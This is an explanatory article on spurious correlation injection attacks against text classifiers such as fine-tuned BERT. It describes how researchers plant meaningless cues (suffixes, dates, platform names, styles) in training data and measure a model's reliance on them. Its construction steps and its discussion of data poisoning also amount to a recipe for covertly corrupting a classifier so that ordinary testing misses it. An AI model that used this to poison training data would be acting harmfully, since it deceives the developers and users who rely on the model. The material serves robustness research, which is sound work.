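# Spurious correlation injection attacks on text classifiers

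## What does it mean to inject a spurious correlation?

A spurious correlation injection attack is a deliberate edit to a classifier's training text that ties a meaningless feature to one of the labels. The classifier may then learn the feature instead of the task. In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) illustrate the danger with product reviews. Suppose most of the training reviews that mention Amazon are positive. A sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, can score well by treating the word "Amazon" as a sign of praise. If most Amazon reviews are complaints once the classifier is in use, it will keep labelling them positive.

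A dataset can contain such a pattern even when its labels are balanced. Yu and colleagues imagine a dataset in which 80% of the Amazon reviews are positive and 80% of the reviews from Yelp, a site for rating restaurants and other local businesses, are negative. If each source supplies half the reviews, the dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the label counts don't reveal the pattern. Yet the platform's name alone predicts the correct label 80% of the time.

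### Classifiers, fine-tuning and test sets

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative, or toxic or harmless. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, illustrate spurious correlations with one of the simplest kinds of classifier. It counts how often each word occurs in a text, multiplies each count by a weight for that word, and adds up the results. The function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) then turns the total s into a probability. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average error on labelled examples. This procedure does not distinguish words that express an opinion from words that merely tend to appear alongside them. In their classifier for movie reviews, the name of the actor Steven Seagal had a larger negative weight than the word "failure".

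Most recent work starts from a pretrained model instead. BERT, which Google released in 2018, first learns general patterns of English by predicting hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. To turn it into a sentiment classifier, Yu and colleagues add a single layer. BERT converts each review into a list of numbers, the added layer converts those numbers into a score for each label, and training on labelled reviews adjusts the layer and every weight in BERT. This is standard fine-tuning, which minimises average error on the labelled examples and has no special protection against spurious correlations. Although the model already has a good deal of knowledge about language, fine-tuning still reinforces whatever lowers the average error, including reliance on the word "Amazon".

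Researchers test a classifier on labelled examples withheld from training. If those examples come from the same source as the training data, they form an in-distribution test set and contain the same accidental regularities. As Wang and Culotta point out, a spurious correlation therefore often does not lower measured accuracy.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper on explaining classifiers' predictions, describes a classifier that relied on a spurious correlation. It was trained to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from those about Christianity, and it labelled 94.0% of the withheld messages correctly. One of the words it relied on was "Posting", a part of the message header that has no bearing on religion. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy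 fell to 57.3%, not far above chance. A second version, trained after people had removed many of the unhelpful words by hand, scored lower on the withheld messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing between the two by in-distribution score would have meant choosing the one that did worse on the web pages.

Researchers call this kind of failure shortcut learning. The classifier has learned a rule that works on the training distribution but is not the rule it was meant to learn. It lacks domain generalisation, the ability to perform well on data from a distribution it was not trained on.

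A shifted test set exposes the failure by changing the relation between the feature and the label. Cue strength measures this relation as the probability that the cue in an example is the one paired with that example's true label. Yu and colleagues train at a cue strength of 90% and test at 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. With two labels, a cue at 50% carries no information about the label, and a cue at 10% points to the wrong label 90% of the time.

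*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) states the same idea formally. In its notation, b(x) is the superficial features of a text x, y is the text's label, and p and q are probabilities in training and testing. The features may be equally common in training and testing, so that p(b(x)) = q(b(x)), while their relation to the label differs, so that p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x)). On this account, the problem is how the features relate to the label, so deleting the features is a poor remedy. For example, the word "not" may be a misleading cue in some dataset, but deleting it changes what the sentence means.

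### Why "spurious" is a judgement

The formal definition does not specify which features count as superficial, and statistics alone cannot determine this. Wang and Culotta's main example is the word "Spielberg". Many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews, so his name correlates with positive labels, just as "wonderful" does. Word counts alone do not distinguish the two correlations, but people treat them differently because they know that "wonderful" expresses approval and that Spielberg could make a bad film. Wang and Culotta therefore asked human annotators to mark a correlation as genuine if, all else being equal, they would expect the word to help determine the label. Two annotators agreed on 96% of the words, and most of their disagreements came from differences in their knowledge of slang and abbreviations.

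In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on some aspect of the input that an analyst thinks should not matter. That judgement depends on the classifier's purpose. A sentiment classifier is meant to detect the tone of a shoe review, but if a classifier predicts how helpful readers will find the review, an analyst may want it to ignore tone. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave each analyst to decide, based on the application, whether a film's genre is fair evidence about its rating.

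Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a much stricter view in *Competency Problems*. They hold that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature and a label is spurious. This includes the correlation between "wonderful" and a review's label as well as the one between "Spielberg" and the label. "Amazing" can follow a negation or appear in a sarcastic remark, and a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They define a competency problem as a task in which no individual feature carries information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ.

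This definition is probably too strict for everyday classifiers, and Gardner and colleagues partly concede this. They accept that a system built only to sort movie reviews can reasonably use the word "amazing", but consider the word misleading when the aim is to test whether a machine understands how language conveys sentiment. They also exempt some grammatical regularities. For example, the pair "have" and "of" almost always settles whether a phrase belongs to a verb or a noun, and they do not count this as an artefact.

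Injection avoids most of this dispute because the researcher can choose a feature that nobody would defend as relevant to sentiment, such as a string of x's added to the end of the word "the". The Amazon example is less clear-cut. If Amazon reviews stayed mostly positive, a company could reasonably let the platform's name influence the prediction. The correlation is a liability only because it may change.

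### From accidental artefacts to planted cues

Interest in planted cues grew out of the discovery of accidental ones. Much of the early evidence came from natural language inference, a task in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. The task should be impossible without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, a large and widely used dataset, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On the more varied MultiNLI it reached 53.9%, against 35.4%. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that a parallel study by Poliak and colleagues found that hypothesis-only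 classifiers beat the most-common-label guess in six of ten inference datasets.

The clues came from how people wrote the data. Crowd workers received a premise, had to invent one hypothesis for each label, and took shortcuts. For a contradiction they often negated the premise, so "nobody", "no" and "never" came to signal contradiction. For a neutral hypothesis they added a purpose or a cause, and for an entailment they replaced a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". Some of these habits match the worked example in the instructions, where the dogs become "animals" and the neutral sentence has puppies running "to catch a stick". Models that read both the premise and the hypothesis also benefited from these clues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had succeeded, and the best of the three models they retrained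 scored 93.4% on the examples that classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

Collecting more data in the same way does not weaken the correlation, as Gardner and colleagues show. Suppose a word is equally common in positive and negative examples, but the data collector discards each negative example containing it with probability r. For every positive example with the word, an average of 1 − r negative ones remain. The expected share of positives among examples with the word is therefore 1/(2 − r), however large the dataset grows. This share is 67% if half of the negative examples are discarded and 90% if eight in nine are, which is the strength of the cues that Yu and colleagues inject.

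A larger dataset makes slighter biases statistically detectable. In the test that Gardner and colleagues derive, a word that occurs n times counts as an artefact once the share of its occurrences with one label exceeds 1/2 + z/(2√n), where a larger z means a stricter test. With z at 2, the threshold is 60% for a word that occurs 100 times and 51% for one that occurs 10,000 times. A stringent version of the test flagged a very large number of words in SNLI, including words as ordinary as "for" and "to". These slight biases also influenced a fine-tuned model. Given single-word inputs, the model assigned the associated label a higher probability for strongly flagged words than for weakly correlated ones, by an average of 14.7% for entailment and 12.5% for contradiction.

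Spurious correlations can also come from sources other than crowd workers' habits. Veitch and colleagues describe a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films get that many reviews, but most romantic comedies do, the restriction by itself creates a correlation between genre and rating. They also describe hidden common causes. If people who review books are both more cheerful and more generous with "helpful" votes than people who review clothes, positive tone and helpfulness will be correlated even though neither causes the other.

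Natural artefacts are hard to experiment with, however, because they are numerous, they overlap with real meaning, and nobody knows the full list. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, which creates a new artefact. A researcher who plants a cue knows its form and strength, and can change the strength without changing the rest of the text.

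Researchers planted spurious correlations before the practice had its present name. In another experiment, *Why Should I Trust You?* added ten artificial features to book and DVD reviews. Each feature appeared in 10% of the training examples of one class and 20% of the other, but in 10% of both classes at test time. The experiment tested whether explanations of individual predictions could help a simulated user choose between two classifiers that looked equally accurate before the correlation disappeared.

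Two 2019 papers planted much stronger cues in natural language inference data to test training methods meant to resist them. He et al. (2019) put a "cheating feature", consisting of a label word and "and", before each hypothesis, for instance "contradiction and". In training, the label word was correct with a set probability and random otherwise; in testing, it was always random. Models with ordinary training tolerated a weak cue, but their accuracy dropped significantly once the probability passed 0.6, and at 0.9 it was about 20% below the level without a cue. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) added the token "0", "1" or "2" at the start of each hypothesis, matching the label 80% of the time. Their unprotected model scored 86.49% on test data with the same correlation and 69.36% when the test tokens were random. The same model scored 78.94% when the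 tokens were random in both training and testing, so the cue raised the apparent score by more than seven points and lowered the score without its help by more than nine.

The term "spurious correlation injection attacks" comes from a paper by Yu and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which uses the attacks to evaluate a new fine-tuning method. One of their two benchmarks follows an earlier experiment by Veitch and colleagues and adds meaningless suffixes to "the" and "and". The other inserts the names of review platforms. Both are meant to mimic the accidental correlations that a deployed classifier might encounter.

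The word "attack" fits these experiments loosely, because the researchers edit their own copy of the data and report what they did. Someone else could make the same edit as a real attack. Tampering with training data to change what a model learns is called data poisoning. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) mentions adding items to a dataset to force spurious correlations as one form of it, but its detection framework does not cover that form. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) similarly relates the learning of rare spurious patterns to robustness against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model acquires from poisoned data. Researchers can build a shifted test set because they chose the cue, but a company that unknowingly trains on edited reviews will usually test on reviews from the same edited collection,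 where the cue still works and the accuracy looks excellent.

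## How is an attack constructed?

A researcher testing a classifier and an attacker trying to corrupt one would edit the training text in much the same way. The procedure has five steps, but the attacker needs only the first four.

1. Choose a cue that has no bearing on the task, such as a nonsense suffix, a date or the name of a country.
2. Choose which labels get it. In some designs each label has its own cue. In others the cue goes only into texts with one label, and the rest stay as they are.
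3. Set the cue strength, prevalence, dose and position. Prevalence is the share of training texts that carry a cue, dose is the amount of cue material in each affected text, and position is where in the text it goes.
4. Edit the training texts. A random draw for each text usually decides what it gets, so that the chosen proportions hold across the dataset.
5. Build the test sets. One has the same settings as the training data, and several shifted ones have other cue strengths.

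### Suffixes on "the" and "and"

In the simpler of their two benchmarks, Yu and colleagues use the suffixes "xxxx" and "yyyy" as cues and attach them to the words "the" and "and". These are stop words, very common words that add little to the meaning of a sentence, so the edit should not change a review's sentiment.

The benchmark includes an Amazon review only if these words occur at least twice in its first 30 words. For a Yelp review, one occurrence is enough because the words are less common in the Yelp data. Every included review therefore has somewhere to put a suffix, so prevalence is 100%.

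One of the reviews complains that a new edition repeats the mistakes of an earlier one. It includes the words "so annoying and frustrating to see that the errors from the CS1 edition", and its label is negative. For a negative review, the random draw picks "xxxx" with a probability of 90% and "yyyy" with a probability of 10%. For a positive review the probabilities are the other way round. If the draw for this complaint gives "xxxx", the passage becomes "so annoying andxxxx frustrating to see that thexxxx errors from thexxxx CS1 edition", and the review is an aligned example. If it gives "yyyy", the same three words get the other suffix and the review is a conflicting example, whose cue points to the wrong label. (The version printed in the paper has five x's instead of four, which makes no difference to the method.)

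The amount of injected material depends on how often the two words occur. In this sentence, the edit changes three of 22 words. Yu and colleagues also ran the experiment with four and eight times as much injected material.

For each label, the training set has 5,000 reviews, about 4,500 aligned and 500 conflicting. Yu and colleagues use a fifth of the training set as a validation set to compare successive versions of each model and keep the best. The validation reviews contain the same suffixes in the same proportions, so this comparison does not reveal whether a model relies on them.

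The test set has 4,000 reviews, 2,000 of each label, and comes in five versions with cue strengths of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. About 400 reviews are conflicting at 90%, 2,000 at 50% and 3,600 at 10%. Yu and colleagues repeat the experiment with five random seeds, each producing a different training set, but keep the test set the same. None of the versions is unedited. Even at 50%, the suffixes are still there, and half of the time they mislead a classifier that relies on them.

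### Platform names

The other benchmark imitates the Amazon reviews case. It mixes Amazon and Yelp reviews, and the cues are the strings "amazon.xxx" and "yelp.yyy", again attached to "the" and "and". The set sizes and test strengths are the same as before. Two faults in the written description make the benchmark hard to reconstruct.

The printed example also disagrees with the stated rule, though this is a smaller fault. The example is a Yelp review of a disappointing breakfast, so each "the" and "and" should gain the suffix "yelp.yyy", but the printed version uses "yelp.xxx". That string also appears three times after each "the", as separate words, and the only "and" is unchanged.

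The larger fault is that the description blurs platform and label. The purpose of the benchmark is to correlate the platform's name with sentiment, but the rule ties the string to the platform: an Amazon review gets "amazon.xxx" 90% of the time, and a Yelp review gets "yelp.yyy" 90% of the time. How well the string predicts sentiment then depends on how sentiment differs between the platforms, and the description supports several answers:

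- In one place it equates Yelp with the positive label. If all the Yelp reviews are positive and all the Amazon reviews negative, the cue strength is 90%.
- If the platforms are split 80 to 20, as in the example that motivates the benchmark, the string matches the label with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%.
- The description also gives 5,000 training reviews per class for both platforms. If each platform contributes equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the string says nothing about sentiment and the strength is 50%.

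The reported scores fit the 90% reading best. In the test set with a nominal strength of 10%, one baseline classifier scored only about 15 out of 100. A classifier that relied only on the string would still be right about 26% of the time if the platforms were split 80 to 20, and half of the time if they were evenly split. But if the platform determines the label, as the 90% reading implies, a classifier can also succeed by telling restaurant reviews from product reviews, without using the sentiment or the string. Anyone repeating the experiment should work from the code that Yu and colleagues released.

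### Coin flips and one-sided cues

Veitch and colleagues, whose experiment inspired the suffix benchmark, create the correlation differently. They start with 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, count four or five stars as positive, and keep only the first 20 tokens of each review. (A token is a word or part of a word that a language model handles as one unit.) A fair coin flip, Z, then determines the suffix. If Z is 1, "and" and "the" become "andxxxxx" and "thexxxxx", and if Z is 0, the suffix is "yyyyy". The paper's appendix gives "and" and "the" as the edited words, but the main text gives "the" and "a".

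The coin flip ignores the label, so at this stage the suffix is uncorrelated with sentiment. Veitch and colleagues then create the correlation by resampling the data, discarding reviews so that half of those left are positive and Z equals the label Y in just 30% of them. If the four combinations of suffix and label were equally common initially, they would keep every review in which Z and Y differ and three in seven of those in which they match. The resampling leaves 13,315 training reviews and 3,699 test reviews.

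With two labels, a match rate of 30% is as informative as one of 70%, because the suffix "xxxxx" becomes a sign of a negative review instead. In the terms used for the other benchmarks, the cue strength is 70%, well below the 90% that Yu and colleagues use.

Given the same source reviews and the same strength, the two recipes would produce training data with the same distribution, because in both cases the suffix is unrelated to anything else in the review once the label is fixed. In practice, subsampling throws away reviews, whereas editing according to the label keeps them all. The advantage of the coin flip is that it fits the causal theory in the same paper, which treats Z as a variable in its own right and concerns how the same review would have read had Z been different. Swapping the suffixes produces exactly those alternative reviews, which are useful for measuring how much a classifier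 relies on the cue.

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, add the cue to only one class. Their method, Seamless Spurious Token Injection (SSTI), inserts dates, country names or HTML tags (the codes that format web pages) into a chosen proportion of the texts with that label. In a sentence from a financial dataset, for example, "adjusting to the present situation" becomes "adjusting to the 2014-09-25 present situation".

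The main experiments vary the proportion of affected texts from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. Each affected text receives either a single token or enough tokens to equal 5% or 10% of its original length, placed at the beginning, at the end or in random positions. At 10%, the financial sentence gets two dates. HTML tags are often added in pairs, with the closing tag somewhere after the opening one. Mateos Salles and colleagues apply the method to film reviews with two classes, financial texts with three, multiple-choice questions with five and biographies with 28.

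In the suffix benchmarks, every or nearly every review has a suffix, and only the choice of suffix is informative. With SSTI, the presence of a date identifies the class with certainty, so the cue strength in training is always 100% and the experimenters vary the prevalence instead. The absence of a date is also informative. If half of the positive reviews in a balanced dataset contain a date, only a third of the reviews without one are positive. The paper sometimes describes the SSTI proportion as a share of all training samples, but its sample code applies it to the texts of the chosen class. If the proportion is applied as in the code, an SSTI proportion of 50% in a balanced dataset with two classes means that a quarter of the training texts carry the cue.

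Mateos Salles and colleagues also use different test sets from Yu and colleagues. They test each model on clean text and on text with the same one-sided injection as in training. They also add the cue to test texts of every class to find out whether it can control the predictions.

The attacker also chooses how varied the cue is. The dates can all be identical, come from a pool of 50 or 100, or be different almost every time. The sample code draws them at random from the years 1900 to 2100. To exploit a cue this varied, a classifier has to learn that dates in general go with one class, rather than memorise a particular date. Mateos Salles and colleagues have released their software, which can add any of these cues to a public dataset with a few lines of code.

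### When does a token count as spurious?

*LoRA Users Beware* also offers a formal definition of a spurious token. It rests on conditional entropy, which measures how much uncertainty about the label y remains once one knows that a text contains the token t:

H(y | t) = −Σ p(y | t) log₂ p(y | t)

The sum runs over the labels. With two labels, the entropy is 1 bit if the token is equally common with both and 0 if it occurs with only one. A token that goes with one label 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and at 70% the figure is 0.88. By the definition, a set S of tokens is spurious for a label if

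H(y | tᵢ) ≪ H(y | tⱼ)

for every token tᵢ in S and every token tⱼ outside it. In other words, each token in the set leaves far less doubt about the label than any other token in the vocabulary.

Rare words are a problem for this definition. A word that occurs in a single review has an entropy of zero because it has appeared with only one label. A word that occurs in three reviews from a balanced dataset has a one-in-four chance of also having zero entropy. Any large collection of text contains thousands of such words, and the definition, taken literally, puts them all in S. When Mateos Salles and colleagues plot the entropies of tokens in clean datasets, they leave out tokens that appear in fewer than 50 texts, a sensible precaution that is not part of the definition. The test that Gardner and colleagues derived for artefacts handles the problem better because it requires a more lopsided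 split for words with fewer occurrences.

A cutoff of 50 can also hide an injected cue. The IMDB film-review training set has 12,500 positive reviews. If each gets one random date from a 200-year range, the dates are spread over about 73,000 possible days, and hardly any date will occur 50 times. If each date counts as one token, the filter excludes almost all of them, although together they identify the class perfectly. Mateos Salles and colleagues note that the definition extends to sequences of tokens, but it would have to cover categories such as "any date" to catch this cue.

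Words that are relevant to the label also satisfy the definition. "Unwatchable" probably has a very low entropy in film reviews, and a sentiment classifier should use it. Mateos Salles and colleagues accept that some correlations between tokens and labels are meaningful and study only irrelevant ones, but the inequality doesn't include a test for irrelevance. Low entropy can produce a list of candidates, which a person then has to judge, much as the annotators did for Wang and Culotta. The list may also be incomplete, because a cue with a strength of 70%, like the one in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, has nearly as high an entropy as an ordinary word.

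### Where the correlation comes from

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues classify spurious correlations by the process that generates them in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026). The label can produce the cue directly, a hidden common cause can influence both, or the correlation can arise from how examples are selected. They evaluate invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which trains a model on several datasets, called environments, and discourages it from using relationships that vary between them. Each simulation therefore has two training environments with different cue strengths, plus a test set in which the cue is reversed.

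The simulations cover three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and distinguishing descriptions of thrillers from those of romances.

For label-generated cues, Grunenwald and colleagues use a procedure similar to that of Yu and colleagues. Each class has a neutral word, such as "moon" and "sun" for the book reviews or "pine" and "ash" for the films. They insert the word before every occurrence of common function words such as "the", "of" and "in", which spreads the cue throughout the text. The word matches the label 70% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test set. Before adding the words, they corrupt 20% of the training labels at random to keep the text's real content from overwhelming the cue. In a task with two classes, a classifier that judged every text correctly by its content would then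 match only 80% of the training labels, the same average rate as the injected word.

Confounding takes more work to simulate because a hidden variable U has to influence both the label and the cue. The simulation sets U to a random class for half of the examples and to the true label for the other half. Where U differs from the true label, the simulation replaces the label with U with a probability of 80% for the book reviews and the news, and 50% for the films. The injected word indicates U with an error rate of 1% in one environment and 10% in the other. In the test set, the word always indicates the wrong value of U, and Grunenwald and colleagues score the predictions against the original labels.

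For the book reviews, these settings make the injected word a better guide to the training labels than the text. The simulation changes about 20% of the labels, so a perfect reader would match about 80% of them. The injected word matches about 94% in one environment and 86% in the other. The design is also only partly confounding. In half of the examples, the true label determines U rather than U affecting the label, which is closer to a label-generated cue.

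How the environments differ matters as much as how the cue arises. In these experiments, only the link between U and the injected word varies, but Grunenwald and colleagues discuss two alternatives. If the influence of U on the label varied instead, the environments would no longer share a stable rule for IRM to find. If U became more or less common, its influence on the label would stay the same, but the best prediction from the visible text could change because a given cue would be stronger or weaker evidence about U.

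Veitch and colleagues simulate confounding through the labels alone, without changing the text. In one experiment, the classifier predicts whether a review is helpful, and the review's sentiment should not affect the prediction. They label a review helpful if its number of helpful votes exceeds a threshold, and they set different thresholds for positive and negative reviews so that 30% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative ones are labelled helpful.

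Selection bias also leaves the text unchanged. Grunenwald and colleagues take a feature that the texts already have and keep more of the examples in which it fits a chosen pattern. For the book reviews, the feature is the star rating, and the pattern is that helpful reviews are favourable and unhelpful ones critical. For the news articles, the feature is length, and the pattern matches the shortest quarter with world news, the next with sport, the next with business and the longest with science and technology. For the films, the pattern is that romances have long descriptions and thrillers short ones, and descriptions of medium length are removed. Examples that fit the pattern make up 70% of one environment and 90% of the other, and the test set contains only examples that don't fit it.

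*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) likewise creates synthetic correlations by subsampling Amazon reviews and Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Because only 8% of the Jigsaw comments are toxic, the paper first balances the classes. It then uses 50,000 training and 50,000 test examples from each source.

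Strictly speaking, this selection is not injection, and it gives less control. A star rating or article length may be related to many other properties of the text, such as vocabulary or level of detail, so a classifier that fails on the reversed test set could be relying on any of them. The coin-flip recipe avoids this problem because the suffix is assigned at random before selection begins.

### Styles, topics and sentence patterns

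Nonsense suffixes are easy to control, but they are unlike most accidental correlations in real data. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) consider such cues too simple and too easy to detect, and build a benchmark with seven subtler types. The first five use restaurant and other reviews from Yelp and short texts labelled by emotion. The last two use beer reviews, where the task is to predict the rating for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth).

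| Type of cue | More common with higher ratings | More common with lower ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Single term | the word "honestly" | no added word |
| Synonyms | one of 15 phrases, such as "frankly speaking" | no added phrase |
| Category | a sentence naming a country | a sentence naming a city |
| Register | formal rewriting | casual rewriting |
| Author | imitation of Shakespeare | imitation of Hemingway |
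| Presence of a topic | an added passage about aroma | an added passage about appearance |
| Attitude to a topic | praise for the aroma | criticism of the aroma |

Zhou and colleagues first delete every natural occurrence of "honestly" from the Yelp reviews, so the word appears only where they add it. Because the task has five ratings, the probability of adding it rises by 25 percentage points per star, from 0% for one star to 100% for five. They multiply these probabilities by a parameter λ between 0 and 1, using values of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 for the training sets. In the reversed test set, the word is most common in one-star reviews.

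The parameter λ controls the strength of the correlation, but it differs from the cue strength in the two-label experiments. When λ is 0.6, a five-star review names a country 60% of the time and a city 40% of the time, while a one-star review always names a city. A country therefore still rules out a one-star rating, but a city becomes much weaker evidence of a low rating.

The category cue tests whether a classifier can learn a correlation with a whole group of words. The training reviews use 150 countries and 60 cities, and the test reviews use 46 other countries and 40 other cities, so memorising the training names doesn't help in the test. To use the cue, the classifier has to recognise the new names as countries or cities, which a pretrained language model can often do.

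To add style cues, Zhou and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 rewrite the texts. This gives up the main advantage of injection, which is that the experimenter knows exactly what has changed. A suffix changes a few words in a fixed way, but a rewrite in the style of Shakespeare changes nearly every word in the text and may weaken or strengthen the opinion. Zhou and colleagues evaluated the quality of the rewritten datasets, but this check cannot give the same assurance as an edit that leaves the other words alone.

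An experimenter can test how well they control a cue by checking whether a short program can detect it. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in existing datasets, sorts candidate cues into lexical, structural and relational ones and requires each to have an expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false for any text. A suffix or an HTML tag meets this requirement, so the experimenter can measure its prevalence and strength exactly. Formality does not meet it, so the experimenter knows which instruction the rewriting model received but not how formal each review turned out to be.

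The topic cues are easier to control because they consist of passages from real reviews. Zhou and colleagues join a palate review to a separate review of the beer's aroma or appearance. In one version, only the subject of the added passage matters, and its rating is random. In the other, the passage is always about aroma, and λ is the probability that its rating equals the palate rating. The reversed test set pairs the lowest palate rating with a fairly favourable aroma review and the highest with a fairly critical one. This cue is more realistic than a suffix but more debatable as a spurious correlation, since drinkers who like a beer's aroma may well like its palate.

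Sentence structure can also serve as a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) use templates, which are fixed sequences of parts of speech. For example, the template for "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. They take pairs of names from a database of facts derived from Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a book and its author, and give each type of fact its own template. The wording is deliberately vague, such as one thing having "a fundamental association with" another, so that only the grammar indicates which type of fact a sentence expresses. The training set has 21,606 sentences covering 17 types of fact.

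To break the correlation, Shaib and colleagues put a pair of names into the template of a different type of fact. They also keep the template and replace the words with antonyms or random words of the same part of speech. A model still answered "France" to one of the resulting nonsense questions, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The experiment is related to attacks on classifiers but differs from them because the model has to complete a sentence with a name, and the template is tied to a subject area instead of a label. A version for classifiers could give positive and negative reviews different sentence patterns, but this edit would be harder to make than adding a suffix. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that syntax is difficult to separate completely from meaning.

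Some cues have meaning for the model before the attack begins. Grunenwald and colleagues also use ActorCorr, a set of film reviews in which software replaces some actors' names with Morgan Freeman or Adam Sandler. The replacements pair Freeman with positive reviews and Sandler with negative ones in all of the edited reviews in one training environment and 85% of them in the other. In the main experiment the prevalence is only 5%. A pretrained model has already been trained on a lot of other text containing both names, probably in different contexts, so if it labels a review negative because of Sandler's name, the injected correlation may be only part of the reason.

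## How can reliance on the cue be measured?

The main tool is a comparison of accuracy at different cue strengths. Every example in a shifted test set is either aligned or conflicting, and the cue strength q is the share of aligned ones. If a classifier's accuracy is a on aligned examples and c on conflicting ones, its accuracy on the whole set is

A(q) = q·a + (1 − q)·c

This is a straight line in q with slope a − c. The line is flat for a classifier that ignores the cue. A classifier that uses only the cue gets every aligned example right and every conflicting one wrong, so its accuracy is q.

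Scores on two test sets with different cue strengths are enough to recover both accuracies, because two points determine a line. The slope is the difference in scores divided by the difference in cue strengths, and extending the line to q = 1 and q = 0 gives a and c.

### The Amazon results

In the suffix experiment on Amazon reviews, the standard fine-tuned BERT of Yu and colleagues scored 92.39 at a cue strength of 90% and 49.33 at 10%. The score fell by 43.06 points over a range of 80 percentage points, a slope of 53.8 points per unit of cue strength. Extending the line to cue strengths of 100% and 0% adds 5.4 points at the top and subtracts 5.4 at the bottom, so the classifier was right on about 98% of aligned reviews and 44% of conflicting ones.

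The table gives the same calculation for two other classifiers. One trains only a linear layer on the output of a frozen BERT. The other, a stripped-down variant of the method Yu and colleagues propose, predicts from averages of BERT's lowest layer.

| Classifier | Score at 90% | Score at 10% | Implied accuracy, aligned | Implied accuracy, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 92.39 | 49.33 | 97.8 | 43.9 |
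| Frozen BERT with a linear layer | 87.90 | 17.83 | 96.7 | 9.1 |
| Lowest-layer features only | 89.83 | 12.40 | 99.5 | 2.7 |

These figures are approximate because Yu and colleagues report F1, not accuracy. F1 combines precision (what share of the texts given a label deserve it) with recall (what share of the texts deserving a label get it). The two measures are usually close when the two labels are equally common. For example, recalls of 95% and 85% give an accuracy of 90% and an average F1 of 89.97%. The standard fine-tuned model's scores at 70%, 50% and 30% also lie within 0.13 points of the line through the end points, so the approximation seems good here.

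At a cue strength of 90%, as in training, the three classifiers score within five points of each other, although one relies almost entirely on the suffix. A single score can't separate a from c. For example, a score of 92.39 is compatible with any accuracy on conflicting reviews from 24% to 100%. The ordinary test can even rank the wrong classifier higher, since one that ignored the suffixes and judged 88% of reviews correctly would score below the one that uses only lowest-layer features.

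A researcher who knows the cue can split the ordinary test set into aligned and conflicting examples and score them separately, so a shifted test set isn't strictly necessary. But the split gives a less precise estimate of c. At a strength of 90%, only about 400 of the 4,000 test reviews are conflicting, so the standard error is about 2.5 points. At 10%, 3,600 are conflicting, and the standard error falls to 0.8. The three strengths in between add little information about reliance, but they show whether the line is straight.

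The line will be straight only if the aligned examples are of the same kind in every test set, and so are the conflicting ones. Random suffixes guarantee this. Veitch and colleagues' experiment on review helpfulness does not, because it varies the correlation by changing how many votes a review needs to count as helpful. Aligned reviews may therefore be easier to classify at one correlation strength than at another. The results still show heavy reliance on the cue, since an unprotected classifier trained at a strength of 30% did worse than chance at 80%.

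Several published measures are fractions of the slope. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) uses the unbiased accuracy gap, which is accuracy on the official test set minus accuracy on a balanced one where cue and label are uncorrelated. With two labels, this equals (q − 0.5)(a − c). For the fine-tuned BERT, the gap is about 21.5 points at an official strength of 90%, but the same classifier would have a gap of only 5.4 points at 60%. Gaps from different studies are therefore comparable only after dividing each by the difference in cue strength between its two test sets. Zhou and colleagues report the drop in F1 between an ordinary test set and a reversed one, which also depends on cue strength. This drop is harder to convert because their tasks have more than two labels and their cues become gradually more common from one rating to the next, so no single q describes a test set.

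### Changing only the cue

A more direct test is to change the cue in a text, leave everything else alone, and see whether the prediction changes. The share of predictions that change is the flip rate. Veitch and colleagues call a classifier f counterfactually invariant to a property Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where X(z) is the text as it would have read if Z had been z. In their suffix experiment, they swap the suffixes and count the flips. The test also works on unlabelled text because it doesn't compare predictions with true labels.

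With two labels, the flip rate is closely related to the slope. Let u be the share of texts that the classifier gets right with the aligned cue and wrong with the conflicting one, and let v be the share it gets wrong with the aligned cue and right with the conflicting one. The flip rate is u + v, while a − c is u − v, so the flip rate is at least a − c. Since v can't exceed 1 − a, the flip rate is at most (a − c) + 2(1 − a). For the fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews, swapping the suffix would change between 54% and 58% of predictions.

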